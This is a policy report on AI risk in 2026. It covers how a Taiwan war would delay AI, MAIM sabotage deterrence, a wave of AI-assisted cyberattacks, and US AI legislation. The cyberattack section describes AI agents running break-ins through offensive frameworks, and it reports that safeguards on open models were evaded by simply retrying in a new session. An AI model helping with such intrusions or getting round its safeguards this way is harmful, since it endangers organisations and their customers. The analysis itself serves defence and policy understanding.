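| No new chips, and algorithms take two years to improve as much as they used to in one | 9.0 | 7.0 years |

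The biggest uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving without new chips. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need computing power. But a shortage gives them a strong reason to use it efficiently, and the gains so far have been large.

The stock of AI chips has grown much larger since the gloomiest forecasts appeared, because of spending like Amazon's. A government could now put together a very large project without new chips by diverting existing ones from commercial use. AI agents also now do some of the work of improving AI, which could keep algorithms advancing. If labs are already close to AI that can do most of its own research, a war might come too late to make much difference.

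New factories in Arizona offer only limited protection against losing Taiwan's chips. TSMC announced its first plant there in May 2020 and began mass production in late 2024, so even a rich company with government support needed more than four years. The plant makes good AI chips but accounts for only a small share of TSMC's output. At least at first, its chips also had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so they would be of little use if war closed the route. Companies are building packaging plants in Arizona to end this dependence.

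If the fighting stays mostly around Taiwan, a war seems more likely to delay frontier AI by one to three years than by fifteen. A longer war that destroyed factories in several countries could easily delay it by seven years or more. A short blockade might delay it by only a few months.

### Would the delay make AI safer?

Under the break-even condition given earlier, if a war delayed a milestone from two years away to four and a half, more safety work would get done before the milestone as long as more than 44 percent of each year's preparation survived. That threshold doesn't sound very hard to meet, at least for researchers and legislatures outside the countries at war.

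But the people with the most influence over frontier AI would be in the countries at war. Their governments might first pool the remaining chips in a national project. In the calculation above, this alone shortens the delay by more than a year. It would end the race between American companies, which could help, since no lab would have to cut corners to beat another American lab. It would also give one government control of the most powerful AI at a time when courts and legislators tend to defer to the military. Davidson and colleagues worry about this sort of concentration of power in their report on coups.

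Wartime secrecy would also make the risks from AI harder to manage. In peacetime, labs publish some of their safety research, outside evaluators test some models, and employees sometimes resign and say why. In a secret wartime project, all of this could be illegal. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a reasonable analogy. Its scientists took seriously the risk that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it could not. But the public had no say, and nobody outside the project could check the work. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one, only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

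The Manhattan Project also shows how a war can speed up one technology while holding back most civilian research. The United States went from a small research effort to a working bomb in about three years. A government that thought AI could decide a war over Taiwan would give it the same priority. It might well think so, since several news organizations have reported that the American military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. In a shortage, commanders would get chips first. Safety researchers, who also need computing power for their experiments, would have to argue that their work was as urgent as weapons work.

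Cooperation between the United States and China would suffer most. It is already limited, but in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a war that killed thousands of soldiers on both sides, even a statement like that would be difficult for years. An agreement to limit frontier AI, the task that most needs both governments, would be close to impossible, and the extra time would not help them reach one.

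A war over Taiwan could make AI computing harder to limit even after the war ended. Today a handful of companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced AI chips, so it is fairly easy to track who has them. After losing Taiwan's supply, every major power would want factories of its own. Once those existed, limits on AI computing would need the consent of many more governments.

How a war over Taiwan would affect AI risk depends largely on whether leaders see AI as central to the conflict. If they fight over territory and national pride, chip production would fall, AI labs would mostly wait, and some safety work could catch up. If they decide that AI will determine who wins, the same chip shortage would delay AI less and lead to much more dangerous AI projects. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the world would be.

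### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If governments come to see AI as decisive, they may not wait for a rival to finish building it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would have good reason to sabotage the project first, because the rival might either succeed and dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI.

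They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each side knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, so neither tries. They think this already roughly describes the situation, because AI projects are exposed to interference. They also think governments should try to make it stable by telling one another what would provoke a response, building large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on ways to show that they are not making a secret bid for dominance. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

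The idea is attractive because it doesn't require governments to trust each other. It would also slow a race without a treaty, which the United States and China are unlikely to sign soon. And it involves few people, so a deeply divided country could take part as long as its leaders could make credible threats.

It is less clear whether anyone would believe the threat. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project will lead to a disaster with probability $p$, and that sabotage would prevent the disaster with probability $s$. If the government would lose $L$ from the disaster and $C$ from sabotage, including the likely retaliation, the threat is credible only if $spL > C$. When the rival has nuclear weapons, $C$ could be enormous, so the government has to be fairly sure both that the danger is real and that sabotage would work.

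The first doubt concerns $p$. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, since progress can come from a better algorithm as well as from a big new data center. No event as unmistakable as a Cold War missile launch marks the approach to superintelligence, so a government could easily attack over a false alarm or notice too late that a rival was close. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information or an exact line. That is partly right, because nuclear powers have long been vague about what would make them use their weapons. But if AI progress became very fast, a misjudgment of a few months could matter much more than it did with missiles.

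The second doubt is about $s$. The Gulf strikes are the best evidence so far of what attacking data centers achieves, and that evidence is mixed. A few cheap drones put two cloud regions out of normal service for more than six months. But most customers moved elsewhere, no frontier project stopped, and the Emiratis responded by planning dispersed and better protected sites. A state that expected sabotage would do the same for its most important AI project, and would keep copies of the weights in several places. Sabotage would then only delay the project, perhaps by months, and the threat of a delay may not deter a rival that thinks it is about to win.

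Third, even if the threat worked in calm periods, it might make a crisis worse. A government that expected an attack on its data centers would have reason to hide its work, rush it, or attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the ways a race to AGI could end in catastrophe, and MAIM relies on keeping that possibility open. Iran attacked Amazon's sites when it was already at war and had less to lose by escalating. Bombing a data center on American or Chinese soil in peacetime would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but if the victim can't tell what caused a failure, or blames the wrong country, the attack may not deter anything.

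Defenders of the strategy can answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone writes about it. Israel did not need a written strategy to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a government that feared a rival's AI as much might act just as suddenly. On that view, it is better to settle in advance what each side would regard as a provocation. The most useful parts of the proposal are probably those that make attacks less likely, such as direct lines between leaders and ways to check on each other's projects, which would be worth having even if nobody ever threatened a data center.

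They would also require more unity among leaders than the theory assumes. A promise not to seek dominance means little if the next president may drop it, or if an AI company can ignore the government that made it. When one minister threatens sabotage and another denies it, a rival has to guess which to believe, and a wrong guess could start a war.

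## AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers used AI agents to break into companies and public bodies in dozens of countries, including some of the richest and best governed. The attacks are direct evidence about the misuse of AI. They are also the best test of the view that state capacity matters for managing AI risk and public trust does not, because stopping them mostly takes work by technical staff and very little help from the public.

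### How large was the rise?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, described the attacks on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that three NCSC officials had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Victims in several sectors had suffered harm ranging from outages to a takeover of their systems. The officials gave no numbers.

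Japan has numbers because companies there must report leaks of personal data. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counted these reports of leaks through unauthorized access in 2026:

| Month | Reports | Reports per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

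The daily rate in early October was more than nine times the rate in April. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that there were only 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year. The cumulative count of people affected since April is about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once.

But one attack can produce many reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a single attack on the Japanese firm Plaid on November 13 that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, so a few such attacks could produce a huge jump in reports. The commission's figures are also provisional, and they leave out banks, telecommunications companies and government bodies, which report elsewhere.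 They don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, although *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

Security companies' own counts rose less steeply. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms. Most saw incidents rise sharply in October, many by 30 to 100 percent. But Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7's total rose 41 percent without an increase in severe incidents. Most of these firms sell protection and can profit from alarm, so reports of a smaller rise deserve extra weight.

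American agencies have published no totals for AI-assisted attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure, reports only "numerous incidents" affecting federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title makes the warning sound more alarming than it is because an executive order directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence."

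The FBI named no victims or culprits. Five federal departments and the CIA disclosed breaches that autumn (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), but hackers may have carried out some of them without AI. Officials attributed most of November's technology outages in the United States to technical faults (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

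Attacks almost certainly rose, since a British agency, a Japanese regulator and most of the firms Reuters asked all saw an increase. The size of the increase is much less certain, and the ninefold rise in Japanese reports probably overstates it.

### Why attacks became cheaper

Most of the attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs let an AI model carry out the stages of a break-in with little supervision, and their developers meant them for testing an organization's own defenses. The NCSC says attackers ran them on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who told a conference in Virginia that November that hackers could easily get around the safeguards on older open models, sometimes just by trying again in a new session.

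The frameworks reduce the skilled labor needed for an attack. The FBI found that one of them let people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to controlling its cloud systems in under three hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempted attack in a hundred succeeds and that a success is worth $20,000 to the attacker, so an attempt is worth $200 on average. If an attempt takes a day of a skilled hacker's time at $500, the attacker will leave that victim alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, the attack is profitable. An attempt on a simulated corporate network cost close to that with the best open model in AISI's tests. The attack would also be profitable against every similar organization, so small firms and hospitals that attackers used to ignore become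 targets.

The NCSC saw attackers use no new weaknesses. Its officials wrote that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks, and CISA likewise advises organizations to install updates promptly, limit what they expose to the internet, and strengthen logins. The frameworks are easy to detect for now because they make many attempts quickly. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC cautioned that future versions may be stealthier.

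This is encouraging, but good practice has limits. A company with excellent security can still lose its customers' data when a supplier has a breach, as Plaid's clients did. Also, most of the weaknesses are old, but some are new. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers apparently used an AI tool to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. Organizations can't patch such a flaw until someone develops a fix.

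### How quickly governments responded

General warnings came well before the attacks. The Record reported that by May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer was telling organizations to prepare for a "patch wave," a rush of software updates as AI uncovered old flaws. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months.

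Specific warnings took longer. The framework that the NCSC says is attracting the most attention came out in July, and hackers were misusing it by August. The FBI issued its first public alert about it on November 13. By then it had disappeared from GitHub, where it was hosted, but this did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

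Even capable agencies seem to have been slow to notice the attacks. On November 3 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC said attacks had been rising since September. It may have known earlier and warned potential victims privately.

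Japan's politicians reacted sooner, probably because well-known companies were already announcing leaks. By October 12 the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space," according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 30 the government promised emergency measures. CISA published its guidance on November 30. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes an FBI program, announced the next day, to help organizations prepare. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts at about the same time, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

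AI also helped software makers, who responded quickly. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP. But Johnson writes that the widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the American outages, much as a faulty security update disrupted Australia in 2024. Organizations therefore have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of breaking their own systems.

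The shortage of people to help victims was harder to fix. On October 29 the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A moderate rise in cases is enough to cause such a shortage. A firm that can handle 20 cases a month and gets 18 can help everyone fairly quickly, but if cases rise by half, to 27, seven victims a month go without help. The attackers were apparently short of people too. When one American company tried to pay its ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

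### The United States, Britain and Japan

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of the national cyber agency | CISA had about 3,300 in January 2025 and 2,400 by the end of that year | The NCSC opened in 2016 with about 700 and belongs to a much larger intelligence agency | A new office opened in July 2025 with a few hundred |
| Duty to report | Differs by state and industry; a 2022 law set a 72-hour limit for critical infrastructure, but left the details to CISA | 72 hours for serious leaks of personal data and for outages at essential services | A first report within about three to five days for serious leaks of personal data |
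| Cooperation with companies | Mostly voluntary, with legal protection for companies that share information | Voluntary and confidential, with free help from the NCSC | A 2025 law provides for a joint council and for reports from infrastructure companies |

Relative to population, Britain had more staff at the NCSC in 2016 than the United States had at CISA by the end of 2025. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because CISA also works on physical security and many American cyber specialists are at the FBI or the National Security Agency.

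CISA lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and resignations. The government also disbanded a board that investigated major cyberattacks and a council through which companies and officials could discuss threats in private. At the end of September it stopped funding a center that had warned state and local governments about attacks. The next day, a government shutdown sent most of CISA's remaining staff home, and a law protecting companies from lawsuits for sharing information about threats expired. Congress revived the law six weeks later, but only briefly. Another funding dispute put most of CISA's staff on furlough in February 2026. CISA also missed its October 2025 deadline for the reporting rule and put it off until May 2026, so the duty to report was at best a few months old when the attacks increased.

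There is little evidence that these cuts caused the American breaches. The NCSC had no comparable upheaval and published its warning only six days before CISA did. Hackers also broke into many organizations that CISA does not run. The cuts probably did more damage to less visible work, such as helping a county government recover from a break-in, but there are no public figures on how long such victims waited for help.

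### Money, skills, law or trust?

Underinvestment explains much of the damage. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap," meaning that organizations put off replacing old systems for years. Some also did not use help that was already available. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, relays the agency's advice that operators of critical infrastructure should take up that help and invest much more. A shortage of incident responders also contributed, because thousands of them cannot be trained in a month. Differences in legal duties explain why Japan could measure the surge while Britain and the United States mostly described it without figures.

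Public trust explains much less. In recent rounds of the World Values Survey, about a third of people in Japan and slightly more in the United States said that most people can be trusted. Politics is far more hostile in the United States, but hackers did well in both countries. A server with an old flaw is equally vulnerable whether its engineers admire or despise their government. They can install the update either way, and their employer can order them to.

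The Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks were different, because stopping them required millions of people to change their behavior. This contrast supports the view that trust matters less for tasks that a few thousand specialists can do. But state capacity didn't prevent the attacks either. Britain, Japan and the United States have capable governments, yet most of the vulnerable systems belonged to companies or to public bodies that managed their own computers. A government can require these organizations to fix their systems only if it has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them.

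Nobody has published comparable figures on how many organizations hackers broke into in each country, or how quickly the victims recovered. Without these figures, researchers cannot check whether more trusting countries did better than others with similar wealth and skills. Ghana and Argentina also had attacks, but a few reported cases are weak evidence of how poorer countries cope.

A narrower kind of trust, between security staff and officials, does matter, and law can create some of it even in a divided country. A company that has just lost its customers' data may fear that asking the government for help will lead to a fine. The NCSC has promised not to pass on what victims tell it to the data protection regulator without their consent, and the American law on sharing information also exists partly to reduce such fears.

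Fragmentation can also damage state capacity. CISA became a partisan target after its first director, Chris Krebs, vouched for the security of the 2020 election and Donald Trump fired him. When the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget in 2025, it accused CISA of censorship over its earlier work on false claims about elections. The administration was shrinking many other agencies too, so CISA might have lost staff anyway. Still, the case makes it harder to treat public trust and administrative capacity as rival explanations, because hostility between the parties can weaken the agency responsible for cyber defense.

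### Could repeated attacks wear down trust?

The attacks might reduce trust, even if trust did little to stop them. People who are repeatedly told that their data has leaked may conclude that neither companies nor the government can protect them. Fraud could do more harm than outages, because criminals can use leaked details to send convincing messages that appear to come from a bank or a tax office. People who have learned to ignore such messages may also ignore a genuine warning in a later emergency.

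There is some evidence that cyberattacks can reduce confidence in government. In 2020 a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away emergency patients. Political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Gomez surveyed Germans about the attack and found that it reduced their confidence in the government. But they did the survey soon after a frightening event, so it can't show whether the loss lasted. Months of smaller breaches may also affect confidence differently from a single attack on a hospital.

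Estonia is a counterexample. In 2007, attacks that Estonians widely blamed on Russia disrupted the country's banks, news sites and government websites. Ten years later, the government had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of a security flaw. Estonians kept using digital government services, and just over half of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election voted online. Open communication, quick repairs and, in 2007, an obvious suspect seem to have helped. The attacks of 2026 came from many groups, and most victims don't know who was responsible, so people may be more inclined to blame their own government or the companies that held their data.

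## AI lawmaking and political violence in the United States

The partisan hostility that made CISA a political target could also keep Congress from regulating AI companies. That would matter well beyond the United States, because most of the leading companies are American. By the end of 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, though California and New York had. But Democrats and Republicans sometimes took the same side, and some of the hardest fights were between members of the same party.

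### How much the parties dislike each other

The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) gives the average rating of the opposite party as 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024 among people who spoke to an interviewer. People who completed the survey without an interviewer gave ratings 6 to 8 points lower, probably because they felt less pressure to be polite. The 1978 survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" rather than the parties, so the long-run drop is somewhat uncertain. Low ratings don't necessarily mean hatred, and people may be thinking of politicians rather than ordinary voters.

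Republicans and Democrats don't seem to trust each other much. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans’ Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey from that spring, found that only 7 percent of Republicans said they trusted the Democrats in their own state, and 5 percent of Democrats trusted the Republicans in theirs. Distrust had grown on both sides since 2024. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats saw MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, as a serious threat to the country, and 72 percent of Republicans said the same of the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing group.

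### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In 2025 some people who worried about AI safety expected it to become as partisan as pandemic safety had become in 2020. They predicted that liberals, many of whom do office work that AI might take over, would turn against AI, while business owners and manual workers would welcome cheaper labor and services. Conservatives would also use AI to shrink the government bureaucracy. On this view, AI safety advocates would do best to ally with the left. The forecast assumed that AI would develop slowly enough for ordinary politics to matter.

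The split is less clear in the polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September by AP-NORC, a polling center. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, though they disagreed about the environment and competition with other countries.

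Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Republicans make up at least a quarter of American adults, so most Republicans cannot have been among the opponents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* also found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

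Other pollsters asked about the dangers of AI more directly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large gap between the parties. But when Narrative Strategies, a consultancy, let registered voters pick their concerns from a list, it found Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats about losing control of AI.

| Opinion, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
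| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Concerned about humans losing control of powerful AI | 44% | 50% | Narrative Strategies |

The forecast was more accurate about the trend. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had that worry in 2023, compared with 61 percent and 44 percent in the latest figures. The gap has opened in the predicted direction, but only because liberals became more worried, as the share of worried conservatives hardly changed.

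One possible cause of the new partisan gap on AI is that Trump, who has championed AI, returned to the White House in 2025. Partisans often change their views when the presidency changes hands. In the Center for Communication and Civic Renewal survey, the share of Democrats who expected things in the country to get worse rose by about 50 points after Trump took office, while the Republican share fell by 30. If distrust of Trump explains much of the gap on AI, the gap could close or even reverse under a Democratic president.

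Neither party has a firm reputation on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reports that Democrats led by only 51 to 46 percent in a poll that made voters choose between them. This probably makes a deal between the parties easier, since neither has to give up a popular position.

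But politicians could ignore the worry about AI, because few people based their vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll dates from early summer, before the alarm about AI grew louder in September.

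### The failed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies had lobbied for a similar measure. Their argument has some merit, since a company that must obey fifty different laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and a small company may give up.

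The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats could not have done this without them. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the ban, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. The vote overstates how united senators were, because some supporters of the ban voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the ban failed mainly because of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Republicans from states with AI laws had a reason to side with Democrats, whom they opposed on almost everything else.

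In November 2025, Republican leaders made a second attempt to ban states from enforcing AI laws. They wanted to attach the ban to the annual defense bill, but again lacked the votes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. State laws therefore stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them, though the threat of lawsuits may have discouraged some legislators from passing new ones.

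### What the states did

In 2024, California legislators passed a bill that would have required safety tests for frontier models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying from AI companies and some fellow Democrats. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes.

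| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply in full | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

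Lobbying weakened these laws more than partisanship did. New York's legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Democrats controlled both states, so Republican opposition could not have stopped either law. Polarized countries commonly keep legislating this way, because in many states one party is firmly in control and the main political divide is with other states.

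Republican states have passed AI laws too. Texas adopted one in 2025 that bans certain harmful uses, such as AI designed to encourage suicide. Republicans in Washington and Utah disagreed over a Utah bill, written by a Republican, that would make AI companies publish safety plans. The White House told Utah's legislature in February 2026 that it opposed the bill.

The state laws are some evidence that dispersed power protects a society. California could act when Congress did not, and because several leading labs are based there, its rules affect models that people use everywhere. But a fine of $1 million is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. A state also can't negotiate with China or control chip exports, so some of the most important decisions about AI still require the federal government.

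### Why Congress did not pass a law in 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI law in June 2026 that offered something to each side. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have let the federal government override state AI laws for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

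House Democrats rejected the draft, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, within hours, although a Democrat had helped write it. Unions and consumer groups disliked it too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The opposition looks more like real disagreement than tribal hostility. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within three years will not want to give up state laws for that long unless the federal rules are much stronger, while someone who thinks the state laws only create paperwork will see the same bargain as generous.

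By September, pressure on Congress had grown. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way to do it. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, judged that only one, a fairly weak measure on the cost of electricity, had a plausible chance of passing before the election.

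Industry lobbying can't fully explain the delay that autumn, because leaders of some frontier labs were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump refused, saying that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Partisanship probably mattered most at this point. Voters agreed across party lines, and a majority of Republican voters thought AI was moving too fast. But Republicans in Congress had little to gain by defying a president of their own party just before an election, so Congress did not reach agreement.

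### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into its own groups, which focused on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead the group.

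Both networks backed Republicans and Democrats, which made it harder for AI to become a purely partisan issue. Republicans who voted for safety rules could hope for financial help, as could Democrats who opposed them. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

It is hard to know how much the money mattered in November, because a candidate who loses in a landslide would usually have lost anyway. Lobbying also works partly through fear, and election returns don't show that effect. If legislators think writing an AI bill will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, some won't write one.

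### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an early count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that flipped from Republican to Democratic.

Commentators disagree about whether AI contributed to the Democratic victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits part of the victory to Democrats' use of anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle view, that AI influenced voters through other issues, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the rich. Jain's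 finding that only 6 percent of voters called AI a top issue supports Hashim (2026), and the AP-NORC poll suggests that few people saw the Democrats as clearly better on AI.

The clearest votes on anything related to AI were local. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and Goldman Sachs warned, according to Hashim, that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all disliked data center construction, Democrats most of all. But people may vote against a data center because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, without being concerned about AI. If the industry builds the same data centers elsewhere, the measures will change who lives near them more than how safe AI is.

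The president can still veto a new federal law. Hashim reported on the morning after the election that Democrats might have 56 of 100 Senate seats and 261 of 435 House seats. They would then need 4 Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected.

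Some Democrats will probably defect. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI because candidates with very different views won. Trahan (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed limits on AI and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She helped write the June draft, however, so she has an obvious interest in reading the result that way. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

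So Congress can pass a strong AI law only if Trump accepts it or a large group of Republicans breaks with him. Republicans do sometimes break with their leaders on AI, as they did in the 99–1 vote in 2025, but that vote left existing laws alone. Passing a new law is harder because its supporters also have to agree on what it should say.

### Threats and violence

While Congress argued, some opponents of AI turned to threats and a few to violence. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. There seems to be no official national count of such incidents. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) says American police have arrested "scores" of people who protested or defied local leaders at meetings. That figure is not a count of violent acts,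 since people can be arrested just for refusing to leave a microphone.

A few incidents were much more serious. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers." Four days later someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. According to the authorities, he had written about AI as a threat to humanity, so the attack seems to have been motivated by opposition to AI itself rather than to a data center. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

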